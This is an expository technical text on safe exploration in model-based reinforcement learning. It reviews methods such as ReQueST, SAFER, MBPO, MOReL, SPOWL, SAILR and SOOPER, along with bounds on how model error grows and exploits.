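In one test, an agent trained in one corner of a two-dimensional map and then started from the opposite corner, close to a trap. A program provided the labels in place of a person. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which could request labels only for real trajectories, never learned about the trap in training, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

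The new fact in this example came from the labels, not from imagination. Ordinary imagined rollouts did not reach the trap. The method solved the task with λ = 0, which let it query any position on the map, whether or not the world model predicted a way to get there. Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that queries confined to predicted transitions should fail. In a car-racing game, however, confining queries to predicted transitions worked best, and they note that unrealistic images are hard for a person to judge. Training the world model also carried a risk, because it learned from random real actions, some of which may be unsafe. They suggest reusing the model to spread that risk over many later tasks, or learning the model from safe demonstrations.

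Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried safe demonstrations by real people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours moving around a 3D arena that contained three apples and, in one version, an open cliff edge. They were asked to explore thoroughly and avoid falling off. Contractors also spent a total of 10 hours judging short imagined clips. For each clip, they drew a curve showing how good each moment was, with negative values close to the edge. The agent then planned its actions with the learned world model and reward model.

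Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard model-free agent, and all the falls in ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. The model-free agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case, but it learned to collect all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. In a second version of the task, the reward signal depended on the spacing between blocks, and the danger was bumping into them. The model-free agent learned to push the blocks apart for a permanently high reward, and only the ReQueST agent could do the task.

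One variant closely resembles the stairwell example. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a violation, retrained the world model and collected new labels. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, although its world model had been trained without any recordings of falls. The model did not need to predict a fall, because the recordings showed the edge from nearby and the people labelling the clips understood what lay beyond it. The approach therefore needs a visible zone around the danger and data collectors willing to enter that zone. Some dangers have no such zone. In an example from Rahtz and colleagues, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly when its grip opens. People must also be able to recognise the danger, and Rahtz and colleagues doubt that people will always recognise tampering by future AI systems.

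The remaining option is to include accidents in the data. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for driving, using failures staged in the CARLA simulator. Thirteen partly trained agents drive with random noise in their controls until something goes wrong. A competent agent, called the expert, also drives with noise and with scripted lapses, such as braking late when it could still stop in time. At every state that any of these agents reaches, the expert records what it would have done and rates how good the situation is. The dataset contains 22.06 million steps, or about 25 days of driving, and includes 30,566 collisions.

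A world model learns from these data to predict the next 1.6 seconds, including the probability of a collision. A planner scores possible manoeuvres by their predicted return minus a penalty for collision risk. Qu and colleagues tested the system on 76 routes using a driving score that combines progress and infractions and has a maximum of 1.

| Version of the system | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
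|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert's recorded choices | 0.65 | 19.5 |
| Planning in the model, no risk penalty | 0.62 | 20.6 |
| Planning with the risk penalty | 0.70 | 12.7 |
| After a million steps of its own driving | 0.77 | 8.8 |
| Retrained with more staged failures, mainly to cover pedestrians | 0.80 | 5.5 |

Planning in the model brought no clear benefit until the planner took collision risk into account. The last gain in driving score is not statistically significant, although the improvement in the score's infraction component is. It is also hard to say how much the expert's advice contributed, because DreamerV3, trained on the same enlarged collection without the advice, scored 0.82 and had only 1.1 pedestrian collisions per 100 kilometres. Every version in the table learned from staged failures, so the comparison does not show how a model trained only on competent driving would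 have done.

The experiments also suggest how far such knowledge generalises. The million steps of further driving raised the score in the towns where the system drove, but not in two towns that had supplied no data. More worryingly, the model rarely predicted the system's own crashes. For collisions in the training data, it put the chance of a crash above one half in at least 95 per cent of cases once impact was a second away. When the finished system crashed, the model's estimate exceeded one half during the last 1.6 seconds in only about 5 per cent of cases. Like the robot at the open door, a planner that avoids whatever its model rates as dangerous will mostly crash where the model predicts no danger.

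SAFER depends on a simulator into which engineers had already built vehicles, pedestrians and collisions, and on an expert that had trained there for 11.8 million steps. All the tests took place in simulators too, so they don't show whether lessons from staged crashes hold on a real road. Qu and colleagues suggest staging recoverable failures on a proving ground, with a safety driver in the car.

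## How model error grows and how a policy exploits it

The first claim in Premise 3 is that the world model is accurate where the imagination policy goes. SAFER already gives a reason to doubt this, since its model rarely predicted the system's own crashes. More generally, small prediction errors grow over a rollout, and training steers the policy towards whichever errors raise its predicted reward.

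### From one wrong step to a wrong rollout

A one-step error is the difference between what the model predicts from a real state and what actually happens next. In an imagined rollout, only the first prediction starts from a real state. Each later one starts from the prediction before it, so it carries forward the earlier errors and adds its own.

Suppose a worn wheel makes the delivery robot turn 1 degree for every metre it drives, while its model predicts that it goes straight. The predicted position is off by less than 1 centimetre after 1 metre, but by about 3.5 metres after 20 metres. By then the real robot has hit the corridor wall, while the model still places it in the middle of the corridor. Driving 20 times as far makes the error about 400 times larger.

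The drift can also compound, because it takes the rollout into states unlike those in the data, where each new prediction is worse. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect on a simulated running robot. With an ordinary network, the predicted states began to blow up after about 10 steps. With layer normalisation, they stayed within bounds. Layer normalisation rescales the network's internal signals at every step, which limits how far a single prediction can move the state. The imagined state's distance from its starting point can then grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. This keeps errors from exploding, though the predictions may still be wrong.

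### Why training finds the errors

Training a policy amounts to comparing many behaviours and keeping those with the highest predicted return. Suppose the robot compares 100 routes that are all worth 5 points, and its model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 7.5. The robot picks that route and gets 5 points instead of the predicted 7.5. With 10,000 routes, the highest estimate would be nearly 9, so a more thorough search leads to a larger overestimate.

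Errors are usually larger where data are scarce, so the route with the highest predicted value is likely to pass through unfamiliar places. Qu and colleagues point out that a driving planner that selects the manoeuvre with the highest predicted value tends to choose ones that its model overestimates. When the agent tries such a manoeuvre in the real environment, the result corrects the model. Chen and colleagues compared active and passive DreamerV3 agents, and they attribute the passive agents' poor results largely to the lack of this correction. A bold imagination policy that never acts in the real environment lacks it too.

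### A bound on the gap

To bound the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality, let rewards lie between −R and R, and assume that the model knows the reward function. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that reward errors matter less than errors about the next state. Let e be the model's one-step error, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its probability in the real environment. For example, if the chance of a skid is 10 per cent in the model and 12 per cent in reality, and the two agree about everything else, e is 0.02.

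Let Vₜ be the policy's expected return when it acts in the real environment for t steps and in the model from then on. V₀ is the policy's value in the model, and Vₜ approaches its real value as t grows. The gap between the model value and the real value is therefore no larger than the sum of the sizes of all the changes from Vₜ to Vₜ₊₁.

Each of these changes comes from a single step, at which the real environment instead of the model determines the next state. Both versions then continue in the model, where the return from any state lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), because R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ). At worst, the error moves a share e of the probability from the best possible state to the worst, which changes the return by 2Re/(1 − γ). Discounting shrinks this by γᵗ⁺¹, so

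|Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ| ≤ γᵗ⁺¹ × 2R/(1 − γ) × E[eₜ],

where E[eₜ] is the expected error at the state and action that the policy reaches after t real steps. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ). If ε is the average of the errors under these weights, adding up all the changes gives

gap ≤ 2γRε/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much future return a wrong step can affect, and the other reflects how many steps can go wrong. Chen and colleagues prove this form of the bound in their paper on RECON. The bound is one of a family of results called the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration.

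With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the multiplier is 19,800, so an average error of 0.001 allows a gap of up to 19.8. Values lie between −100 and 100, so they cannot differ by more than 200. The bound exceeds 200, and therefore gives no information, when the average error is above about 0.0101.

| Discount factor | Multiplier of ε | Gap allowed at ε = 0.001 | Largest possible gap | No information above ε = |
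|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 | 0.18 | 20 | 0.111 |
| 0.99 | 19,800 | 19.8 | 200 | 0.0101 |
| 0.997 | 221,556 | 222 | 667 | 0.0030 |

A model with a low average error can still fail to predict a disaster. Suppose the robot reaches the open stairwell door after 45 steps, and its model is perfect except that it predicts a floor beyond the door. With γ = 0.99, this one error has a weight of 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁵, so ε is 0.0064. Even an ε this small allows a gap of 126.

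The average also covers the states that the policy would visit in reality, and the agent cannot measure it before the policy has run. It can only measure the error on data that some other policy gathered. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a bound for this case. It contains the measured error εₘ and the largest difference επ between the two policies' action probabilities in any state:

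gap ≤ 2γR(εₘ + 2επ)/(1 − γ)² + 4Rεπ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, this bound gives no information once επ exceeds 0.005, even if the model is perfect on the data. A designer who uses a bold policy in imagination and a cautious one to gather data deliberately makes the two differ by far more than that. In that case, the worst-case theory does not support the first half of premise 3.

### Why practice can be better than the bound

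Part of the looseness comes from counting the same probability more than once. The derivation lets the model misplace a new share of the probability at every step, even after the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much of the probability the model still has in the right place. If each step misplaces at most e, this is at least (1 − e)ᵗ after t steps. For rewards between −R and R, their result becomes

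gap ≤ 2R × [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))].

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the bound on the gap falls from 19.8 to 18.0 for an error of 0.001, and from 200 to 100 for an error of 0.0101. But the error must stay within e in every state, not just on average. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their bound exactly, so nobody can improve on it without assuming more about the environment.

Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the model is certain that the robot will stop after 30 centimetres, but the robot always stops after 30.1, e takes its maximum value of 1, although the difference hardly matters. Yu and colleagues describe an alternative that measures the distance between the predicted and the true state. It assumes that nearby states have similar values, which they say is generally impossible to verify. This assumption is false at the top of a staircase,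 where moving a few centimetres can make the robot fall.

The bound also assumes that every error replaces the best outcome with the worst, while real errors may partly cancel. Nor does it account for a model's ability to generalise. Janner and colleagues measured this by training a model on one policy's data and testing it on later policies. The error rose as the policies moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more data. Under their worst-case bound for short rollouts, the best rollout length is zero steps, which means not using the model at all. When the measured rates replace the worst case, some use of the model is justified.

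These are good reasons to expect a model to work near its data and where small differences have small effects. They do not apply at the open door, where the model lacks data and a small movement determines whether the robot falls.

### Three restraints from 2019 and 2020

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), developed by Janner and colleagues, limits the length of imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a real state in the stored data and lasts k steps, so errors have little time to grow. MBPO generates many short rollouts instead of a few long ones, and an ordinary model-free algorithm learns from them. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, once the model is good enough, each update often uses 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones.

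On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as its model-free counterpart did after 3 million. On a hopping robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were fairly accurate but gave worse policies, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts, Janner and colleagues found little sign that the policy exploited the model's errors, and the model tended to underestimate real returns.

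Yu and colleagues' MOPO instead changes the reward. The imagination policy receives r − λu, where u is an upper limit on the model's error at that step. If u is a true upper limit and λ is large enough, the penalised return in the model never exceeds the real return, so a policy that scores well under the penalty also does well in reality. The required penalty is 2γRe/(1 − γ) in the notation above, so with γ = 0.99 an error of only 0.005 cancels almost all of the highest possible reward. In practice, MOPO estimates the error from the model's predicted variance, with no guarantee that the estimate is high enough.

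The method in *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known ones, where it can guarantee a model error of at most α, and unknown ones. When an imagined rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to a HALT state and receives a large negative reward at every later step. Apart from a term for errors about the starting state, a policy's value in this pessimistic model can then exceed its real value by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², the familiar bound with α in place of ε.

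MOReL's guarantee also shows what the caution costs. If the best possible policy first enters an unknown region after T steps, the agent may fall short of it by up to

2R/(1 − γ) × γᵀ,

in addition to the terms for model error. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1 this is 127 points for T = 45 and about 10 for T = 300. Unknown regions include places where the model happens to be right but the agent can't establish it. Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty like theirs lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground, which HALT rules out.

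Current work still uses all three ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a MOPO-style penalty on long imagined rollouts and applies the method to real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in unknown regions, as MOReL does, but without the large negative reward. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO and adapts rollout length to the model's uncertainty.

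### Failure in a perfect model

Offline model-based methods can fail even when the model has no error. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. The uncertainty penalties fell to zero because there was no longer any model uncertainty. The score of a leading penalty-based method dropped from 106.6 to 17.2 on one hopping dataset and from 87.7 to 7.2 on a walking dataset. Scores on running tasks fell much less.

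The cause lies in the short rollouts. Suppose the robot's data end at the lobby entrance and its imagined rollouts last 10 steps. Some points inside the lobby are then reachable on the tenth step but never earlier, whatever the policy does. The rollout stops there, so the agent never tries an action from those points. It still relies on the critic's estimates for them, because each training target has the form

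reward + γ × critic's estimate for the next state.

Training never corrects the estimates at the edge. If one is too high, the error spreads back to earlier states and the policy learns to move towards the edge, which raises the estimates further. Sims and colleagues call this the edge-of-reach problem. In their benchmark runs, the critic's estimates implied imagined rewards of about 100 million, but the imagined rewards stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional world, correcting the values of just the edge states fixed the problem, although these made up only 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

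Their remedy, RAVL, trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate for each next state. With the true dynamics, it scored 101.6 and 101.2 on the two datasets. They argue that the older penalties worked largely by accident, because uncertainty tends to be high in the same distant states. They add that the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and that both problems may occur together elsewhere.

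An agent that gathers its own data can extend how far imagined rollouts reach, because they can start from any state it has visited. A cautious data-gathering policy adds starting states slowly, and adds none in the regions it avoids. Exploring in the model while gathering real data cautiously can therefore make the edge-of-reach problem worse, even if the model predicts perfectly.

Short rollouts alone don't guarantee sound learning, because MBPO has other weaknesses. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) reports that, with settings that had worked on one set of simulated robots, MBPO failed to improve the policy on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Without the imagined data, MBPO reduces to its model-free counterpart, so the paper identifies those data as the cause. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) followed up using a set-up where errors could not build up over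 long rollouts. It attributes the failures to other faults in how MBPO uses its model, and describes simple changes that fixed the failure on a representative task.

MBPO keeps rollouts short, but Ni and colleagues lengthened them. The critic's estimate at the end of an H-step rollout is weighted by γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.08 after 256, so a long rollout relies much less on the critic. Their agent, NEUBAY, uses no uncertainty penalty. It trains 100 models, picks one for each rollout, and stops the rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Its rollouts commonly last 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, rollouts became shorter, the critic's estimates became far too high, and the average score on 12 movement datasets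 fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

So compounding error does not always require short rollouts. But NEUBAY's performance depends on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with mediocre behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On one of those narrow datasets, adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. A cautious policy is likely to gather data with narrow coverage, so under separation the older restraints may still be needed.

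### What restraint takes away from exploration

Any constraint that keeps the policy near the data also limits what it can discover. Qu and colleagues describe this problem in driving, where a planner can hardly do better than the data unless it goes beyond what its model covers, and there it follows wrong predictions.

The delivery robot faces the same choice. It has no data on the goods lift, which would save 20 seconds, or on the doorway to the stairs, where it could fall. If its model flags both as unknown, MOReL ends the imagined trip at either one, which keeps the robot from practising the dangerous route but also the useful one. A policy with a bonus for uncertainty practises both routes. But the bonus and MOPO's penalty need opposite signs of α in the template from the second section, so a single policy can't have both at once.

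Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), try to get around this by using ensemble disagreement both to give the agent an intrinsic reward and to filter imagined rollouts. The filter learns how much disagreement is normal at each step and flags steps that are well above it. It discards a rollout only if too many steps are flagged, so a rollout can pass briefly through uncertain states and still be kept.

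In a driving simulator, their agent earned an episode reward of 476 after 100,000 training steps, compared with 375 for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449, but it drove 28 per cent further, so the intensity per metre was about the same. The filter protects the policy's training from false predictions, but it does not prevent crashes when the policy drives the car.

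A small experiment by Ni and colleagues shows why this protection matters. An agent chooses repeatedly between two options, and its data cover only one, which pays off half the time. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always takes the familiar option, even if the other is much better. An agent trained on a range of plausible models, without a penalty, learns to try the unfamiliar option briefly and then keep whichever pays more. This agent loses a little when the unfamiliar option is worse and gains a lot when that option is better.

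The agent learned this strategy in imagination but tries it in the real environment. A failed trial does almost no harm here, but at the stairwell it would destroy the robot. If the designer leaves the imagination policy free to explore where the model may be wrong, a high imagined return is no evidence that its plan is safe. A separate check has to run while the robot carries out the plan, and it can't assume that the predictions that made the plan attractive are correct.

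## What makes a real-world policy conservative

Premise 4 is that a designer can identify a cautious policy before knowing the environment well. Whether this is possible depends on what caution means. Broadly, a policy is conservative if its actions remain acceptable even when the model is wrong in the worst way the agent considers plausible. Researchers define "acceptable" in different ways, and each definition requires the designer to know something different in advance.

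### Five senses of "conservative"

In the usual formal sense, a policy is conservative if it stays within the cost budget under every plausible model. Agents such as ActSafe accept only policies that meet this condition. To apply it, the designer needs a cost function, a budget and trustworthy limits on how wrong the model can be.

A policy can instead stay close to behaviour that people have demonstrated, as the robot-arm system MoDem-V2 does at first. This approach doesn't need a cost function, because the demonstrators have already avoided actions that would break something.

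Caution can also be measured relative to the current policy. For example, a company whose delivery robot is already tolerably safe might accept any new policy that is not much more dangerous.

Other researchers require that the agent can always recover. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause propose that an agent track which states satisfy its safety constraint, work out which states can lead to which others, use this to compute a safe subset of states, and stay within it.

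Finally, an agent with two ways of choosing actions can use whichever looks more reliable at the moment. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes SPOWL, an agent that switches this way between a planner and a learned safe policy.

These senses can conflict. Suppose people recorded demonstrations for the delivery robot on Sundays, when the corridors were empty, and always drove at 1.5 metres per second. On Monday the corridors are full. Under the worst plausible model, a trip at that speed causes 0.03 collisions on average, three times the budget of 0.01. At 0.5 metres per second the figure is 0.008, but no demonstration contains that speed. The policy can therefore stay within the budget only by departing from the demonstrations.

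The goods lift produces another conflict. If the robot cannot press the buttons, it may get stuck inside until somebody lets it out. Getting stuck hurts nobody and uses none of the collision budget, but an agent that must always be able to recover would stay out of the lift.

### Staying close to demonstrations

Lancaster and colleagues had a practical reason to rely on demonstrations. Many of a robot's real limits lie in its low-level hardware, where the agent cannot observe them, so it cannot learn to predict the consequences of exceeding them. In all their experiments they also set fixed limits on velocity, acceleration and torque, but found these hard to tune because tight limits can stop the robot from using the force a task needs, while loose ones fail to prevent damage.

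At every step, the original MoDem sampled candidates from the whole range of possible actions and scored them with its world model and value estimates. Both were trained only on data close to the demonstrations, so most of the scores were unreliable. The chosen actions could also differ sharply from one step to the next, which strained the arm.

MoDem-V2 instead samples its candidates from the learned policy, which keeps the model's predictions closer to the region where it has data. In simulation, Lancaster and colleagues counted a violation whenever the robot exceeded the manufacturer's torque limits or pressed on something with more than 100 newtons. This sampling, the gradual handover to the planner, and the penalty for disagreement together gave MoDem-V2 far fewer violations than MoDem. Starting from ten demonstrations per task, it also learned about as fast or faster.

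They also added the changes to MoDem one at a time. The robot was generally safer with the gradual handover and learned faster with the ensemble. But when the task was to lift a juice container out of a bin, adding only sampling from the learned policy, or only the ensemble, led to more violations than the original system had.

On the real arm, MoDem-V2 learned to push objects, pick up the container and turn a water bottle upright in a robotic hand. After about two hours or less of its own data, it clearly outperformed the policy that imitated the demonstrations. This is good evidence that demonstrations can make early exploration much gentler, but not that they prevent all violations, which became rarer in simulation but did not stop. The method also assumes that people can return the robot to a narrow set of starting states after each episode, which suits an arm bolted to a table better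 than a robot in a changing building.

### Switching to whichever looks more reliable

SPOWL needs no demonstrations. Its world model predicts rewards and costs in a compact internal state. Its planner looks three steps ahead and relies on value estimates beyond that. Alongside the planner, the agent trains a safe policy by constrained optimisation, with a strict limit of 0.1 on the predicted long-run cost.

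Before each action, the agent imagines several rollouts of the safe policy and averages their predicted return and cost. It then looks for plans that do at least as well as both averages, and falls back on the policy's own action sequences if it finds none. A last comparison decides what the agent does. It executes the planned action only if

Q(plan) ≥ Q(policy) and Q_c(plan) ≤ Q_c(policy),

where Q is the estimated long-run reward and Q_c the estimated long-run cost. Otherwise the safe policy acts.

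Latyshev and colleagues chose this moving standard after testing fixed cost limits. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the estimated long-run costs are high, and a low limit rules out so much that learning stalls. Higher limits caused a steep rise in violations. Counting only the costs within the three planned steps also failed because the agent detected some dangers too late. A limit of 1 per three-step plan would also allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

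The planner supplied more than 60 per cent of SPOWL's actions. The table compares SPOWL with TD-MPC2, which is similar but ignores safety, and with SafeDreamer, a version of Dreamer with a cost constraint. In both tasks, a simulated robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, and the second task has more hazards. All agents trained for 5 million steps.

| Task and agent | Reward per episode | Cost per episode after training | Cost per 1,000 steps during training |
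|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| PointGoal1, TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 51.5 |
| PointGoal1, SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| PointGoal2, SPOWL | 13.7 | 4.8 | 28.0 |
| PointGoal2, TD-MPC2 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 164.1 |
| PointGoal2, SafeDreamer | 5.2 | 0 | 22.1 |

On PointGoal1, SPOWL's final policy earns almost as much reward as the agent that ignores safety and incurs a small fraction of the cost. The last column matters more for premise 4. A cost of 13.3 per 1,000 steps adds up to 66,500 over 5 million steps, about a quarter of what TD-MPC2 incurred. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training.

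Such violations are hard to avoid in this design. The safe policy starts untrained and learns from the same data as the planner, so neither is safe at first, and comparing them does not make either safe. The comparison also relies on learned value estimates, whose errors a planner can exploit. SPOWL is a good way to learn a safe policy eventually, but a robot working around people needs one from the start.

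### Measuring safety against a backup policy

An agent can be cautious from the start if the designer supplies a backup policy believed in advance to be safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) built an agent called SAILR around this idea. They count certain states as failures and measure a policy's risk by its probability of reaching one, with later failures counting for less.

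When the learning policy proposes an action a in state s, SAILR calculates

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup).

Q(s, a) is the estimated probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the backup policy from then on. Q(s, backup) is the estimate if it follows the backup policy immediately. If Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, backup) by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.

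This measures safety relative to the backup policy, so it can lead to a different decision than an absolute limit would. Suppose a loaded trolley is rolling towards the delivery robot, and its backup policy is to brake. Braking leads to a collision with probability 0.9, and swerving first reduces this to 0.6. A rule that blocks any action with a failure probability above 0.1 blocks the swerve, so the robot brakes and is more likely to get hit. SAILR allows the swerve because 0.6 − 0.9 is negative. Wagener and colleagues designed SAILR's rule to stop intervening where the backup policy cannot help.

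The rule is safe because of an identity known as the performance difference lemma. For the combination of learning policy and backup,

failure cost = backup's failure cost + (average of A)/(1 − γ),

where the average runs over the states and actions that the combination visits. If every action it takes has A ≤ 0, the combination is at least as safe as the backup policy alone. The backup therefore only has to be safe from the states where episodes start, not from everywhere.

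However, small excesses can add up. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of η = 0.001 allows the failure cost to rise by up to 0.1. Errors in the estimate count about twice as much. If Q is wrong by up to 0.001, the bound rises by about 0.2, so a relative standard still requires an accurate model.

SAILR also trains the learning policy to manage without supervision. Whenever the backup policy takes over, the learner's episode ends with a reward of −1, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns from the result. Suppose the algorithm comes within ε of the best possible score on this modified problem. With exact estimates and η = 0, the learned policy's failure cost is then at most ε above the backup's, even after the designer removes the supervision. Its return falls short of the best policy's by at most

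2P/(1 − γ) + ε,

where P is the probability, again with later events counting for less, that the rule would interrupt the best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns cannot exceed 100. A P of 0.05 allows a loss of 10 points, and a P of 0.5 makes the bound useless.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot and on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot that had to keep one link within a height range. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than three standard constrained methods. One variant replaced the estimate with a rule of thumb about the link's height after the next action. This variant had no violations during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe when it ran alone.

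Wagener and colleagues suspect that in some states this rule blocked every available action. The learner could not have avoided the penalty in those states by choosing a different action, and the reward it collected on the way there could have outweighed the −1. So a filter can make data collection perfectly safe without producing a safe policy.

Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's performance guarantee depends on interruptions becoming rare, which the theory does not ensure. Their agent, SOOPER, also uses a backup policy, but adds a world model whose shrinking uncertainty makes interruptions rarer over time.

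### How SOOPER decides who acts

SOOPER's exploring policy acts in both the world model and the real environment. Before each real action, a test determines whether the backup policy takes over.

Suppose the exploring policy proposes an action a in state s at step t. The agent calculates

Φ = cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a).

The cost so far is the discounted sum of the costs incurred in this episode. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the backup policy. If Φ is below the budget d, the robot takes the exploring policy's action. Otherwise, the backup policy controls the robot for the rest of the episode. All of the robot's experience goes into the dataset, whichever policy was in control.

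Ideally, the pessimistic estimate would be the backup's expected cost under the worst plausible model. Searching all plausible models for the worst one is intractable. SOOPER therefore uses the average prediction of its models and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of every step:

Q(s, a) = expected sum of γᵏ(c + λu),

where c is the predicted cost, u the uncertainty about the next state, and k the number of steps from now. Wendl and colleagues prove that this never falls below the worst-case cost, provided that the model's error bounds hold and

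λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × b/σ.

Here C is essentially the largest possible cost per step, n is the number of variables that describe the state, b is the width of the error bounds in units of u, and σ is the standard deviation of the environment's random noise. For example, if C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, b = 1 and σ = 0.1, then λ is 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at a single step adds about 3 to the estimated cost, so an agent that followed the theory could be extremely cautious. In practice the designer chooses λ. In tests on a cart that has to swing up a pole, raising λ made the agent stay within the constraint more reliably but reduced its reward.

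Suppose the budget is 5, the robot has already incurred a discounted cost of 2, and the discount weight γᵗ is 0.9. The exploring policy proposes crossing the polished stone. The predicted cost of the crossing and of the backup's driving afterwards is 1.6, and the uncertainty penalty is 2.0. The total is

2 + 0.9 × (1.6 + 2.0) = 5.24,

which is over the budget, so the backup policy takes over. After more data about stone floors, the penalty falls to 0.8. The total is now

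2 + 0.9 × (1.6 + 0.8) = 4.16,

and the robot crosses. The predicted cost is the same in both cases, and only the robot's knowledge has changed. Any penalty below about 1.73 would have been small enough.

The robot can collect the missing data because the test depends on what has already happened in the episode. If the robot had incurred a cost of only 1 by then, the first total would have been 4.24, and it would have crossed the stone despite the high uncertainty. The robot can therefore explore more in episodes where it has incurred little cost so far.

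The proof of safety works step by step. At the start, the backup policy can complete the whole episode within the budget. An action passes the test only if the cost so far, plus the cost of the action and of following the backup policy afterwards, stays below the budget even under the worst plausible model. So if the next action fails the test, the agent can still switch to the backup policy without exceeding the budget. If no action fails, the total cost stays below the budget throughout the episode.

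Like the budget itself, the proof concerns only expected costs. Wendl and colleagues leave limits that hold for particular states to future work.

### Practising for a world with a backup policy

SOOPER trains the exploring policy in the world model without a cost constraint, but ends an imagined rollout at any action that would trigger the backup policy. The exploring policy then receives as its final reward the return the backup policy would get from that point under the least favourable plausible model.

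Suppose the backup policy would earn 4 more points from a certain junction. With a discount weight of 0.9, an imagined route that collects 1 point and then triggers the backup at that junction is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If another route earns 6 points without triggering the backup, the exploring policy learns to take it. If the best route without the backup earns only 4.2, the exploring policy learns to let the backup take over. With SAILR's fixed penalty of −1, the interrupted route would be worth only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the exploring policy would choose the 4.2-point route.

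SAILR prepares a policy that can eventually run alone, so it should discourage every interruption. SOOPER always keeps the ability to switch to its backup policy, so its final reward reflects what the backup would go on to collect. The safety proof covers the exploring policy and the backup together, and does not show that the exploring policy is safe by itself.

Because the imagined problem has no separate constraint, SOOPER can use an ordinary algorithm, and Wendl and colleagues build on MBPO. They also tested a version whose rollouts continued past the point where the backup would have taken over. Its costs remained high on the cart-pole and race-car tasks because it had no way to learn in training which actions triggered the backup. When rollouts ended at that point, costs fell and the backup took over less and less often.

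The exploring policy also receives an intrinsic reward proportional to u, so both α and β are positive in the template from the second section. Uncertainty about the polished stone raises both the exploring policy's reward for crossing it and the estimated cost in the safety test. So the policy keeps proposing to cross the stone, and the robot does so whenever the penalty fits within the remaining budget.

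The bonus helps the agent find better behaviour and widens the range of policies that pass the test. ActSafe begins with a phase that ignores the task's reward, but SOOPER explores while it learns the task. On the cart-pole task, a small bonus led to too little exploration, and a large one reduced the agent's reward in the short term.

### What the proofs assume

SOOPER has two main theorems. The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The other theorem concerns regret, which is the total return lost during learning by comparison with the best policy that respects the budget. After N episodes,

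regret ≤ constant × Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ measures the most that the data could reveal about the environment's dynamics. Together, the theorems and their setting assume the following:

- The next state is a fixed function of the current state and action plus independent Gaussian noise of constant variance. Wendl and colleagues note that they could relax this to some other kinds of noise.
- Small changes in state or action cause only limited changes in the next state, the reward and the cost, and the designer knows the limits.
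- The dynamics belong to a known family of functions, and the designer knows an upper bound on their complexity.
- The model is calibrated, so that with probability at least 1 − δ its error bounds contain the true dynamics for every state, action and episode.
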